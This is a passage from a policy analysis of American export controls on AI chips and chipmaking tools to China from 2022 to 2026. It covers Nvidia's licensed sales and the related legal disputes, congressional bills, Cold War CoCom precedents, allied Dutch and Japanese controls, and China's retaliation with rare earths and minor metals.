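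The government probably used such a roundabout method because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports: "No Tax or Duty shall be laid on Articles exported from any State." In *United States v. United States Shoe Corp.* (1998), the Supreme Court applied this clause to a harbour charge. The government had called the charge a fee for services, but the justices unanimously held that it was a tax, because it rose with the value of the cargo regardless of how much the exporter used the port. A 15% share of revenue also rises with the value of the goods, and Nvidia received only permission in return, not a service. The Export Control Reform Act also bars the government from charging a fee for considering a licence application. Nvidia was not in a strong position to refuse the payment, since it could not make the sales without a licence, though officials could have argued that it had agreed to pay.

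A tariff avoids the most obvious of these objections. Under section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, the president may restrict imports that threaten national security, and presidents have used it to impose tariffs on steel and other goods. Several doubts remain all the same:

- A court might look at the whole arrangement and decide that a charge on goods that enter the country only to leave it again is a tax on exports under another name.
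- Section 232 is supposed to deal with harm from imports. It is hard to see what harm an H200 does by stopping at an American laboratory on its way to Shenzhen.
- If Nvidia can get a licence only by taking a route on which it must pay, the payment looks a good deal like the licence fee that the Export Control Reform Act prohibits.

American law normally lets a company that re-exports goods reclaim 99% of the import duty, so the arrangement raises little money unless the government withholds that refund. The duty is 25% of a chip's value at the border, which may be less than the price the Chinese customer pays, because Nvidia could declare the lower price it pays its manufacturers for the finished chip.

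Courts may never settle these points. Nvidia has the clearest right to sue, but if it won, it might lose the licences along with the tariff. Opponents of the sales would struggle to show that the tariff injures them personally, which American courts require. A lawsuit also would not address the policy objection that a government earning a quarter of each chip's price has a financial reason to approve the next application. BIS is supposed to judge applications on national security.

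### Ten months of licensed sales

The new policy produced many licences but very little trade in the first half of 2026. Washington approved ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of AI chips had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*, 2026). Li reported in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (2026) that licences were going to more buyers at the time, but deliveries remained negligible.

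The first notable deliveries of H200 chips, to ByteDance and Tencent, came in August. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that the United States allowed each company up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland. By then, Beijing was restricting shipments through its own import approvals.

In the quarter to 25 October, Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China, about half what the H20 had brought in during the quarter before its ban. These sales also mattered much less to the company, because they made up 2.2% of its reported data-centre revenue, which had risen 110% in a year to $107.6 billion. The tariff on the licensed sales would have been at most $600 million.

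The number of chips is less clear. At an assumed price of $30,000 each, $2.4 billion would buy 80,000 H200s. Reuters reported in November that several large Chinese internet companies had obtained about 10,000 each, which is roughly consistent with that estimate. But it also reported that around 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong, pending Beijing's permission to enter the mainland. Nvidia cannot have sold all of those to China in that quarter, because $2.4 billion would then amount to only $4,000 a chip. It may have recorded the sales in other quarters or under customers elsewhere, or intermediaries may have been holding unsold stock.

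If the larger figure of 600,000 H200s is right, their combined TPP equals that of about four million H20s, roughly four times the estimated sales in 2024. American export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China, so under those rules the chips had already reached China, but Beijing was keeping them out of Chinese data centres.

### November 2026

Huang announced his resignation on 12 November, after reports of an affair with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company. American prosecutors are investigating Megaspeed over the smuggling of Nvidia chips, and American officials reportedly suspect the former executive of ties to Chinese intelligence. Huang has since told the Senate that he did not believe she was a spy, never gave her confidential information and did not think Megaspeed was diverting chips. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. A Justice Department official said the department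 had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*).

The political response began before any of these questions were answered. On the day he resigned, members of Congress called for investigations of Nvidia, tighter limits on chip exports and closer oversight of the Commerce Department, as Mollenkamp reported in *Calls for Nvidia probes, new chip export limits intensify* (2026). On Monday 16 November the administration issued new restrictions, including the remote-access rule.

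The next day Colette Kress, Nvidia's finance chief and now its interim chief executive, told investors that the company was no longer shipping licensed Hopper products to China and had left them out of its forecast. She did not explain the decision or say whether it was permanent. CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips* (2026) noted that Nvidia had stopped shipping despite having American approval for the sales.

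Nvidia had a plausible commercial reason for the halt, since there was little point in sending more chips while hundreds of thousands sat in Hong Kong. It also had a plausible political one. It announced the halt five days after Huang's resignation, on the same day as a new board committee on national security and export controls. ABC News calculated in early December that the company had lost more than $2 trillion in market value since October, so giving up 2% of data-centre revenue was a small sacrifice to placate its critics. Beijing's restrictions probably made the decision easier, but they had been in place for months, so the scandal seems to explain the timing better.

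Nvidia's directors voted unanimously on 23 November to reinstate Huang. According to *‘I can’t wait to get back to work’* (Stanciuc, 2026), they said information from the US government had left them confident he posed no national security risk. Huang later disclosed that Trump had called him twice while he was out of the job, and that Vice President JD Vance had offered to have officials reassure the board.

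After his return, Nvidia had still not announced a resumption of shipments by early December, although BIS had not withdrawn the H200 policy and could approve sales case by case.

On 3 December Huang testified to the Senate Banking Committee. He acknowledged that smugglers were getting computers containing Nvidia chips into China and said that Nvidia had complied with the law. It had also built a system called Fleet Intelligence to help locate its chips. But he argued that American companies should be able to sell older generations of chips abroad if the government allowed it. Katie Britt, a Republican from Alabama, called that "totally unacceptable". According to the transcript published by Hendrix, Tim Scott, the Republican chairman, said of advanced chips going to China, "that door must be slammed shut". A year earlier Huang had been lobbying Republicans on the same committee in private.

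The White House was less hostile. Its spokesman said the administration had always wanted the most advanced chips to go to American developers, not Chinese shell companies. That position did not affect the policy on the H200, which was no longer among the most advanced chips.

### Where the controls held

For each period, the table applies the three tests of whether a regime holds. Its last column covers only Nvidia's legal sales, so it excludes any smuggled or rented chips.

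| Period | Written rule | Licensing | Legal sales to China |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 to October 2023 | Strict for the A100 and H100, with a gap for the A800 and H800 | Hardly tested, because the redesigned chips needed no licence | Large |
| October 2023 to April 2025 | Stricter, with a gap for the H20 | Strict for controlled chips | Large, but of much weaker chips |
| April to July 2025 | Gap closed by letter | No H20 licences | None after the letter |
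| August to December 2025 | Unchanged | Open for the H20 at a price of 15% | About $50 million in the quarter to October |
| January to mid-November 2026 | Relaxed for the H200 | Open to ten approved buyers | Trivial until July, then $2.4 billion in a quarter |
| Since 17 November 2026 | H200 still eligible, remote access restricted | Apparently unchanged for the H200 | Halted by Nvidia |

Controls on the chips Nvidia offered to China were restrictive on all three tests only for about three months, from April to July 2025. Before that, the written rule was strict, but Nvidia could still legally sell China a great deal of computing power. Licensing loosened afterwards, but sales for most of the following year were a small fraction of their earlier level because Beijing was rejecting the chips.

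BIS has not licensed Blackwell for China, and Huang failed to change that in October 2025 even though the president was otherwise receptive. So the controls have stopped legal sales of the best chips but not of the previous generation.

The line between permitted and banned chips probably cannot stay where it is. Sacks justified selling the H20 by calling it outdated, and the H200 became acceptable once Blackwell had replaced it at the top of Nvidia's range. Nvidia was already promoting Blackwell's successor, Vera Rubin, in its autumn results. If the test is whether a chip is a generation behind, Blackwell will soon pass it. Export thresholds for computers rose in the same way in the 1990s, as each new product made the last one look harmless.

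### Access to the president

Three of the favourable decisions came within days of a meeting between Huang and Trump: four days in July 2025, two in August and five in December. The timing alone doesn't prove that Huang's access influenced the decisions, because a chief executive would naturally ask for a meeting when he knew a decision was near. The bargaining over the percentage is better evidence, because Trump himself described settling the terms of a national security licence with Huang.

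Access also failed several times. Huang's visits in January and April 2025 did not prevent the H20 ban, and cabinet members talked Trump out of Blackwell sales in October. Access seems to have worked when other people in the administration already wanted the same thing. In July, for example, Sacks favoured the sales on principle and the trade negotiators had a use for them. By November 2026, Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent reportedly disagreed over how to handle chip exports, and a Republican senator wanted to question them together, according to China Money Network's *China Chip Controls Put Nvidia Leadership and U.S. Policy Under Congressional Scrutiny* (2026).

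This kind of lobbying was worthwhile because the executive branch could change the rules without a vote in Congress. Every step from August 2022 onwards was a letter, a regulation, a licence, a tariff proclamation or a verbal assurance. After the April 2025 ban, Nvidia needed three months to persuade the president and a few of his advisers, whereas the satellite makers had to win majorities in both houses, which took them until 2013.

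The gains Nvidia made this way were insecure because officials could close the Chinese market by letter as easily as they had opened it. They had done so while Nvidia was holding billions of dollars of inventory for that market. The 15% arrangement was even less secure, since Nvidia had nothing in writing to show a court or an auditor. By November 2026, after four years of adapting to these rules or arguing about them, Nvidia was forecasting no licensed Hopper sales to China.

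### The bills in Congress

Members of Congress tried from 2025 to take some of these decisions away from the executive. The GAIN AI Act, sponsored by Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, would have required chipmakers to offer advanced chips to American customers before exporting them to China and other countries of concern. The Senate included it in its version of the annual defence bill in October 2025. Nvidia led the lobbying against it and the White House backed the company, according to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026). Nvidia argued that its Chinese sales did not deprive any American customer of chips. Negotiators from the two houses left the act out of the final bill that December.

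Part of Banks's proposal survived in the January 2026 rule, which requires exporters to show that Chinese orders will not delay American ones. Because this is a regulation, however, BIS can waive or rewrite it. Nvidia had accepted a similar restriction, but in a form it had some hope of changing later.

The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would require a way to check where advanced chips are after sale, through inspections, statements from the companies or signals from the chips themselves. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called such requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

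Representative Bill Foster, a Democratic co-sponsor of the bill, said in November that Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that the company could track its chips. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) relays his account from MIT Technology Review. Foster has nothing in writing from Nvidia, and the company did not comment. But three weeks after Foster's statement, Huang told senators that Nvidia had deployed its own technology to help detect smuggling, which makes it hard to argue that the whole idea is infeasible. He added that some customers and countries might not accept the technology.

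Banks returned in 2026 with the AI Overwatch Act, which would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. In July, four months before the scandal, he got it into the Senate's defence bill (WBIW, *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA*, 2026). That did not mean it was likely to become law, because the GAIN AI Act had reached the same stage in 2025 without becoming law. Provisions like these are most vulnerable in the final negotiations, when a small group of leaders and committee chairs decides what stays in a bill that Congress has to pass. A company with the support of one of them, or of the White House, can get a provision removed without winning a vote.

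In 2026 the last of those people was Scott, the chairman of the Banking Committee. He first signalled support for the chip bills on 3 December, the day he presided over Huang's hearing, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include the bills in the defence bill, Faisal reported in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026). By 9 December the House's final version contained the AI Overwatch Act, the Chip Security Act and the MATCH Act, which covers chipmaking tools. The Business Times expected Congress to pass it within days and said criticism of Huang had pushed lawmakers to back the package. At that point none of the chip-sales bills of 2025 and 2026 had become law.

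The scandal probably decided the outcome at this last stage, because it made Nvidia a poor advocate for its own position at the point where the company had beaten a similar bill the year before. Support for the bills had been growing without the scandal, which revealed nothing new about the military value of an H200. Judging from the telephone calls, Huang kept his standing with the president, but that was no longer enough to stop the bills.

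Officials who had approved the sales or been slow to enforce the rules now faced questions too. The Banking Committee authorised a subpoena for Lutnick in case he did not appear voluntarily on 17 December. Some lawmakers talked of taking away his authority over export controls (Mollman 2026, *Howard Lutnick’s Nvidia testimony*), though the White House said Trump had complete confidence in him. After the Loral affair, presidents stopped signing satellite waivers, although the law still allowed them to. BIS may become similarly reluctant to approve H200 licences, whatever its written policy.

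The Blackwell ban is much narrower than the satellite law. It would write into law a limit the administration already observes, and leave the H200 eligible for case-by-case review. Its minimum term of 18 months would end around mid-2028, when Blackwell may be two generations old and Nvidia will have a new reason to call it obsolete.

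## Whether allied governments hold the line: from CoCom to chipmaking tools

BIS could stop Nvidia's sales with a letter because Nvidia is an American company. Most of the chipmaking tools China imports come from other countries, mainly the Netherlands and Japan, whose governments decide what their companies may export. Washington has to persuade those governments or pressure their companies. It faced the same choice during the Cold War, when Western governments coordinated their embargo on the Soviet bloc through CoCom, a committee in Paris.

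### Why each supplier is tempted to sell

Suppose two countries make the same machine and a rival wants to buy it. The sale is worth 10 to a country that sells alone, and 5 to each if both sell. If the rival gets the machine from either of them, both countries suffer a loss of security, *d*. One country's results are then:

| | The other refuses | The other sells |
|---|---|---|
| It refuses | 0 | −*d* |
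| It sells | 10 − *d* | 5 − *d* |

If the other country sells, refusing achieves nothing, because the rival has the machine anyway and the refuser has lost 5. If the other country refuses, the choice depends on how much the rival's gain would hurt:

- When *d* is above 10, each country prefers to refuse, provided it trusts the other to do the same.
- When *d* is between 5 and 10, each country does better by selling whatever the other does. Both therefore sell and end up worse off than if both had refused.
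- When *d* is below 5, both are better off selling, and there is nothing to coordinate.

Real governments also disagree about the size of *d*. A government that sees the buyer mainly as a customer will give *d* a low value, and will regard a request to refuse the sale as a request to give up sales for somebody else's security.

The number of suppliers matters too. ASML is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, so the Dutch government can keep them out of China without worrying that another country will supply them instead. In etching and deposition, which remove and add thin layers of material on the chip, American and Japanese companies compete directly. If only one of those governments blocks sales to China, its companies lose orders to the other country's.

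### How CoCom worked

The United States and its main European allies set up the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, in November 1949. It eventually had 17 members: every NATO country except Iceland, plus Japan and Australia. It had no founding treaty and no power to punish anyone. Each government issued its own licences and prosecuted its own exporters.

The members kept three shared lists, covering weapons, nuclear equipment and dual-use industrial goods. All members had to agree to add or remove an item. A government that wanted to sell a listed item to a particular buyer had to ask the others for an exception, and any one of them could block it. For less sensitive items, governments could approve sales themselves and report them afterwards.

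The veto protected existing controls, because one determined member could keep an item on the list, but it also stopped Washington from adding items that the Europeans wanted to sell. Michael Mastanduno's *Economic Containment* (1992), the standard history of the committee, distinguishes two policies that members argued over. The United States at first wanted economic warfare, an embargo broad enough to weaken the Soviet economy as a whole. The Europeans would accept only a strategic embargo on goods with fairly direct military uses. Washington got something close to the broad version during the Korean War, but the allies cut the lists heavily in 1954, and the narrower policy lasted.

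American aid gave Washington some leverage in the early years. The Battle Act of 1951 directed the president to cut off aid to countries that shipped embargoed goods to the Soviet bloc, but it allowed exceptions. Successive presidents made an exception every time, because they did not want to weaken the alliance the embargo was supposed to protect.

### Britain and the China list

In 1952, while Chinese troops were fighting UN forces in Korea, CoCom's members agreed to embargo about 200 more items for China than for the Soviet Union. The difference was hard to justify after the armistice of 1953. China could get many of the goods through its Soviet ally at a higher price, so the extra controls mostly diverted trade. Britain was also concerned about Hong Kong's economy, and British manufacturers wanted the Chinese market.

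After talks with Washington failed, Britain announced in May 1957 that it would apply to China only the shorter list of export controls used for the Soviet Union. Most other members followed within months. The United States did not punish them, and kept its own near-total embargo on China until 1971.

Britain's decision ended only an unpopular addition to the regime, and the shorter common list survived. It also showed how quickly a control can end once one important supplier abandons it, because the other members had no reason to keep refusing orders that British companies would now accept.

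### The Siberian pipeline

In the early 1980s West European companies were supplying turbines and compressors for a pipeline to carry Siberian gas to Western Europe. CoCom did not prohibit these sales. After the Polish government imposed martial law in December 1981, President Reagan stopped American companies from supplying the project. In June 1982 he extended the ban to their foreign subsidiaries and to European companies that made equipment under American licences.

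Britain, France, West Germany and Italy all objected, although Margaret Thatcher's government was otherwise close to Reagan's. France ordered the French subsidiary of Dresser, an American company, to deliver its compressors, and Britain used a law against foreign interference in trade to order its companies to honour their contracts. Washington barred several of the companies from receiving American goods and technology. The Europeans were especially annoyed because Reagan had lifted an embargo on American grain sales to the Soviet Union the year before.

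Reagan withdrew the sanctions in November 1982 in return for little more than an agreement to study East–West trade together. By 1984 the pipeline was carrying gas to Western Europe. Yet in July 1984 the same governments agreed in CoCom to tighter controls on computers, software and telecommunications equipment. They would restrict technology with clear military uses, but would not let the United States cancel a civilian energy project on which they had already signed contracts.

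### Toshiba and Kongsberg

CoCom's members could also keep the common rule but fail to enforce it. Between 1982 and 1984 Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of the Japanese electronics company Toshiba, sold the Soviet Union large computer-controlled milling machines for shaping ship propellers. The Norwegian state arms company Kongsberg supplied the controllers for the first of them. CoCom banned the sale of this equipment, so the companies told their governments it was a simpler type.

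An employee of a Japanese trading company reported the sale to CoCom in late 1985. Japan's trade ministry questioned Toshiba Machine and at first accepted its denial. The case became public only in 1987, when American officials said the machines had helped the Soviet navy build quieter submarines, which are harder to track. The machines probably helped, but Soviet submarines were already getting quieter before the machines arrived.

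Members of Congress smashed a Toshiba radio outside the Capitol, and the Senate voted to ban all Toshiba products. American companies that bought Toshiba components lobbied against such a broad penalty. The 1988 law banned imports from Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg's trading arm for three years and excluded their parent companies from most federal contracts for the same period. Japan lengthened its prison terms for illegal exports and hired more licensing staff, and Norway also tightened its rules.

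American pressure worked much better here than it had in 1982. Washington was asking two governments to enforce a rule they had already accepted, and the companies depended on American customers. But it took a whistleblower to expose the sale, and Norwegian investigators found that companies in several other CoCom countries had also been selling restricted machine tools to the Soviet Union for years.

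### The end of CoCom and the Wassenaar Arrangement

After the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, Western governments wanted Russia to succeed as a market economy and saw little reason to embargo it. CoCom closed on 31 March 1994. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, began work in 1996 with 33 members, including Russia.

Wassenaar also keeps common lists, but each government decides on its own licences and no member can veto another's sale. Members tell one another about certain refusals, but a second government may still approve the same sale. They agreed that the arrangement would not be directed against any state, so they cannot use it for an embargo on China, which has never joined. Changes to the lists still need consensus, and Russia has been able to block them since it invaded Ukraine in 2022. The United States has therefore negotiated its controls on chipmaking tools with small groups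 of suppliers.

### How far CoCom held the Soviet bloc back

Western estimates in the 1980s commonly put the Soviet Union five to ten years behind in computers and microelectronics. CoCom's share of that gap is hard to determine, because central planning would have produced a large gap anyway. Soviet factory managers earned bonuses for meeting output targets, and new equipment disrupted production, so even the Western machinery they bought legally often took years to install and then performed poorly. Soviet industry also lagged in cars and household appliances, which embargoes mostly did not cover.

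In the late 1960s, Soviet planners decided to copy IBM's System/360 computers so they could use Western software. That committed them to following designs that were already several years old. CoCom made the copying slower and more expensive because engineers could not buy the machines or the tools to make them, but it did not force the planners to copy IBM in the first place.

The best evidence that the embargo denied the Soviet Union something valuable is how much it spent to get around it. Its intelligence services ran a large programme to steal or divert Western technology, and its buyers paid well above market prices for controlled goods. Because the Soviet Union also obtained technology illegally, the embargo's effect can't be measured from legal trade alone. CoCom most likely widened a gap that central planning had opened, particularly in manufacturing equipment, where blueprints were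 of little use without the machines. China's economic system does less to reinforce export controls, because its companies compete for customers and can hire engineers freely.

Mastanduno thinks the committee's strength depended heavily on American conduct. During the détente of the 1970s, the United States, which had pressed for strict rules, became the member asking for the most exceptions. Other governments concluded that Washington applied the controls when that suited it and relaxed them when American companies had something to sell. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, the United States stopped seeking exceptions and the embargo became stricter again.

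Most of the sales that American exporters lost because of the controls were to friendly countries. *Balancing the National Interest*, a National Academies study published in 1987, estimated that the controls directly cost the American economy $9.3 billion and 188,000 jobs in 1985. That total included about $5.9 billion in lost sales to other Western countries and only about $1.4 billion in lost sales to the Soviet bloc. Western customers disliked having to ask Washington before reselling a product, and turned to suppliers elsewhere. The estimate is rough because it relies partly on what companies said they had lost. The study panel recommended keeping the embargo, but with shorter lists applied equally by every supplier and free trade among the countries that applied them.

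### What the Netherlands and Japan agreed to

The Dutch government was already blocking sales under heavy pressure from Washington in 2019, three years before the controls of 2022, when it stopped ASML's first delivery of an EUV chipmaking machine to China at the last minute, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). ASML has never shipped one there.

Chinese chipmakers turned to the previous technology, deep ultraviolet (DUV) lithography, which uses light of a longer wavelength. The better DUV machines are immersion models, which use water between the lens and the silicon to sharpen the pattern. With these machines, a factory can expose the same layer of a chip several times, a method called multi-patterning, to print features that would otherwise need EUV.

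When the United States restricted exports of its chipmaking tools to China in October 2022, Dutch and Japanese companies were free to keep selling most of theirs. The three governments reached an informal agreement in Washington in January 2023 but never published its terms. Japan began to require export licences for 23 types of equipment that July, and the Netherlands did so for ASML's more advanced immersion machines in September, though neither government named China in its rules.

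These controls left out two older immersion models that can still make advanced chips by multi-patterning. In October 2023 BIS claimed authority over these models if they contained any American parts and were going to advanced Chinese factories. The Netherlands introduced its own licence requirement for both models in September 2024, which returned the decisions to the Dutch government. When BIS extended the foreign direct product rule to chipmaking tools that December, it exempted the Netherlands and Japan, which had their own controls.

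ASML can still sell China dry DUV machines, which do not use the water layer, and can sell some older immersion machines under licence. It also maintains the machines already there. Its sales to China grew quickly after the agreement:

| Year | ASML's sales to China | Share of its total sales |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | €2.9 billion | 14% |
| 2023 | €7.3 billion | 26% |
| 2024 | €10.2 billion | 36% |
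| 2025 | roughly €10 billion | nearly a third |

The first three rows come from ASML's annual reports, and the 2025 share comes from Stanciuc (2026), *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*. ASML attributed much of the 2023 rise to older Chinese orders that it could not fill earlier, when demand elsewhere was higher. That is plausible, but Chinese buyers also knew that tighter rules were coming and had good reason to take delivery early.

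Tokyo Electron, Japan's largest maker of chipmaking tools, sells and services machines in China for coating, etching, deposition and cleaning. Its Chinese revenue rose from about ¥0.5 trillion in the year to March 2023 to about ¥0.8 trillion the next year and about ¥1 trillion the year after. China's share of its sales rose from about a quarter to a little over 40%.

American companies also sold heavily in China, so these figures do not mean that the allies took over business the Americans had lost. Applied Materials made 37% of its sales in China in its 2024 financial year, and Lam Research 42%. Most Chinese factories make older chips for cars, appliances and industrial machines, and all three governments still allowed companies to equip them. American companies could also supply some of the more advanced factories. The Congressional Research Service notes that China's leading maker of ordinary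 memory chips, which is trying to make high-bandwidth memory, could still buy American tools in 2025 because BIS had not put it on the Entity List.

### The argument over older lithography machines

In April 2026 Ryan Fedasiuk and Julia Torres of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, published a critique, *The Lithography Loophole*. They thought the EUV ban had worked, but that slow and uneven controls on immersion machines threatened to undo it. The two years between the first American rules and the Dutch extension of September 2024 had given Chinese companies time to stockpile.

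ASML shipped 129 of the relevant immersion machines worldwide in 2024. Fedasiuk and Torres multiplied this by China's 70% share of ASML's immersion sales and concluded that China had received about 90, worth $5–7 billion. They estimated that China's whole fleet, several hundred machines, could print the 1.6 million AI chip dies that Huawei wanted for 2026. That estimate depends on the owners using the machines for this purpose, and many of them make older chips and lack both the other tools and the experience to make advanced ones.

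Their main objection to the current system is that it depends on who the buyer is and what the buyer says it will make. A company that is not on the Entity List can order a machine for older chips, and a factory can later use it for advanced ones. They proposed three changes:

- Controls should depend on what a machine can do, measured by features such as wavelength and how precisely it aligns one layer with the next.
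- A presumption of denial should cover China as a whole.
- ASML should stop servicing immersion machines in China that can make advanced chips. These need specialised maintenance about every six months, and ASML often does the work on site.

They wanted the Netherlands and Japan to adopt these measures by agreement. If that failed, Washington could extend the foreign direct product rule, because ASML depends on American parts, including the light sources for its machines, which its subsidiary Cymer makes in California.

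American toolmakers also complain about the October 2022 rules, which stopped American citizens from supporting advanced Chinese factories without a licence. American companies withdrew their engineers, but Dutch and Japanese companies could still send non-American staff. The sponsors of a bill to close this gap say the current arrangement "puts American companies last" (Congressman Baumgartner's office, *Baumgartner Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Tighten Controls on Sensitive Chipmaking Equipment*). The bill would therefore serve a commercial purpose as well as a strategic one, which makes it harder to present to The Hague as a sacrifice for common security.

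### The MATCH Act

That bill is the MATCH Act, which members of both parties introduced in April 2026. The U.S. House of Representatives' version, the *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026), covers all immersion lithography machines, whatever their performance, and most of the tools that already need an American licence for China. It gives allied governments 150 days to ban sales and servicing, which includes remote diagnosis, software updates and training. If they do not, BIS must claim authority over their companies' tools and apply the ban itself, including to machines with any American content. Existing foreign-owned factories in China, such as Samsung's, are exempt.

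The bill has since become milder. According to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip Commerce of chip export discretion*, an early amendment removed a blanket ban on cryogenic etch tools, which cut deep holes at very low temperatures. In June the bill's sponsor, Michael Baumgartner, offered a revised text as an amendment to the annual defence bill (U.S. House of Representatives, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, 2026).

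| | April version | June version |
|---|---|---|
| Time for allies to act | 150 days | 240 days |
| Possible extension | 90 days | 60 days |
| Licensing policy for sales | Denial | Presumption of denial |
| Servicing | Denial | Licence needed, judged by the same standard as sales |

The June version also requires officials to consult allies on which tools to control. Both texts let Washington lift its rule once an ally adopts an equivalent one, and require Washington to restore it if the ally weakens its controls. In terms of the earlier example, the act removes most of what a government gains by selling while others refuse, but offers much less to a government that agrees. Officials have to report on possible "incentives", but neither text provides any money.

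The Dutch government has promised to do everything in its power to stop the MATCH Act. Its foreign ministry called extraterritorial measures "unacceptable between partners", Stanciuc reported in November. A week later, The Hague Insider's *Netherlands draws red line over US MATCH Act* (2026) described parliament as rallying behind ASML. Prime Minister Rob Jetten called the bill "extremely unwise", according to People's Daily Online's *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (2026), though the Chinese state outlet has reason to play up the quarrel. The EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, objected that allies should agree on such restrictions through consultation.

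These objections are about who decides the policy, so they leave room for the Netherlands to adopt much of it itself, as it did in September 2024. ASML also objects to the policy itself. Its finance chief, Roger Dassen, argued that limiting sales would make Chinese competitors develop their own tools faster. Other critics told the Dutch newspaper Het Financieele Dagblad that Chinese engineers might take apart and copy machines that ASML could no longer maintain, IO+ reported. Representative John Moolenaar replied that Beijing would use the machines to build its own industry and eventually push ASML out in any case.

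Most estimates put the cost to ASML at $1–1.5 billion a year in servicing, but IO+ put the total Chinese sales at risk at up to $9 billion. Under decrees that China adopted in 2026, foreign companies also risk severe punishment if they abandon a contract to obey another country's sanctions, so ASML could break Chinese law by obeying American law.

Dutch critics also point out that Washington was demanding this of ASML while letting Nvidia sell advanced chips to China in exchange for a quarter of the proceeds. The Europeans made the same complaint about American grain in 1982. Nvidia has since stopped those shipments, which slightly weakens the complaint, but BIS has not withdrawn the policy that allowed them.

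*Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), a news report republished by Senator Banks's office, said in July that the Senate's defence bill would include the MATCH Act. IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026) reported that in early December Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, called the act too broad and said it might have to wait until the next year. The Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, arranged two days of talks in Washington to argue against it. But by 9 December the House's final version of the defence bill contained the act.

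### What keeps suppliers together

A shared sense of threat has mattered most. CoCom was strictest during the Korean War and after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, and its members closed it within three years of the Soviet collapse. The Dutch and Japanese governments accept that China should not have the most advanced tools, but neither has treated China as an enemy the way Western Europe treated the Soviet Union. Japan has more reason to, since it is much closer to Taiwan and China's navy.

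American aid helped keep allies in line in CoCom's early years, though its effect is hard to separate from that of the fear of war. The Netherlands has had no comparable offer, but ASML's growth outside China has partly taken its place. IO+ reported in December that China accounted for about a fifth of ASML's revenue, down from 36% in 2024. A company with many other customers can give up Chinese orders more easily, but a slump in demand for AI chips would make those orders valuable again.

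Threats to apply American law abroad have a mixed record. They failed in 1982 partly because a French company could make the essential turbine parts under a licence it already had, so Washington could not stop the supply. ASML needs a continuing supply of light sources from California, which gives Washington much more leverage. The threat seems to work best when the ally can escape it by adopting a similar rule, as the Netherlands did in 2024. Washington then gets most of what it wants, and the ally keeps formal control. A demand on the scale of the April version leaves an ally less room to do this, which makes open defiance more likely.

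Several developments would show that the arrangement was failing:

- The Netherlands or Japan could order its companies to honour Chinese contracts despite American rules, as Britain did in 1982.
- ASML or Tokyo Electron could start replacing American parts so that their machines fell outside American jurisdiction, much as Alcatel tried to do with its satellites. For lithography light sources this would take years, so early orders to other suppliers would be the thing to watch.
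- Allied companies' sales to China could rise in exactly those types of tools that American companies may no longer supply. Total revenue is a poor guide, because most of it comes from tools that all three governments allow.
- Dutch or Japanese licences for servicing restricted machines could become routine while the written rules stayed the same.

None of these would have to happen openly. In the Toshiba case, the Japanese government supported the embargo, but the Soviet Union still got the machines because officials had accepted a false description on a licence application. Chipmaking tools are easier to track than milling machines were, since ASML's engineers visit them regularly. A ban on servicing would end those visits and remove one of the best sources of information about what Chinese factories are doing with the tools.

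## Chinese retaliation and controls in trade talks

Allied governments have responded to American pressure with protests and partial compliance, but China can withhold materials that American factories need. It makes about 90% of the world's rare-earth magnets, which are used in electric motors. In May 2025 Ford closed a Chicago assembly plant for a week because it had run short of them.

### How a target can raise the cost

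Chip controls mainly hurt the companies that sell chips and chipmaking tools, but retaliation also hurts industries with no stake in those sales. Retaliation works best when the retaliating country supplies most of the world's output of a material, buyers need years to find another source, and the material is cheap compared with the products that depend on it. In 2024 the United States imported only about $170 million of rare-earth compounds and metals, roughly what Nvidia earned in China every four days. Yet carmakers can't ship a car that is missing a magnet worth a few dollars.

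Retaliation also gives other industries a reason to lobby. American carmakers had little stake in GPUs, but in May 2025 their trade association warned the administration that magnet shortages could soon stop production lines. The government, which had already been resisting the chip industry, then also had to resist the carmakers, who employed far more people.

China's rare-earth export controls become less effective with use, because each shortage makes alternatives more attractive. In July 2025 the Pentagon agreed to invest in MP Materials, the main American rare-earth producer, and to guarantee it a minimum price, with a large new magnet factory planned for 2028. Washington has the same problem with its chip controls, which encourage China to develop its own chips.

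### What China restricted

China started with minor metals. In July 2023, three days after the Netherlands published its controls on ASML's immersion machines, Beijing announced that exporters would need licences for gallium, used in radar and power chips, and germanium, used in night-vision lenses and fibre optics. In December 2024, the day after BIS restricted high-bandwidth memory, China issued a stricter order. According to a summary by the state news agency Xinhua, *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026), the order in principle barred exports to the United States of dual-use items related to gallium, germanium, antimony or superhard materials, and required stricter checks on graphite buyers.

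These controls leaked, as American ones do. In the five months after the ban, the United States imported about as much antimony oxide from Thailand and Mexico as it had in the previous three years combined, although neither country mines much antimony.

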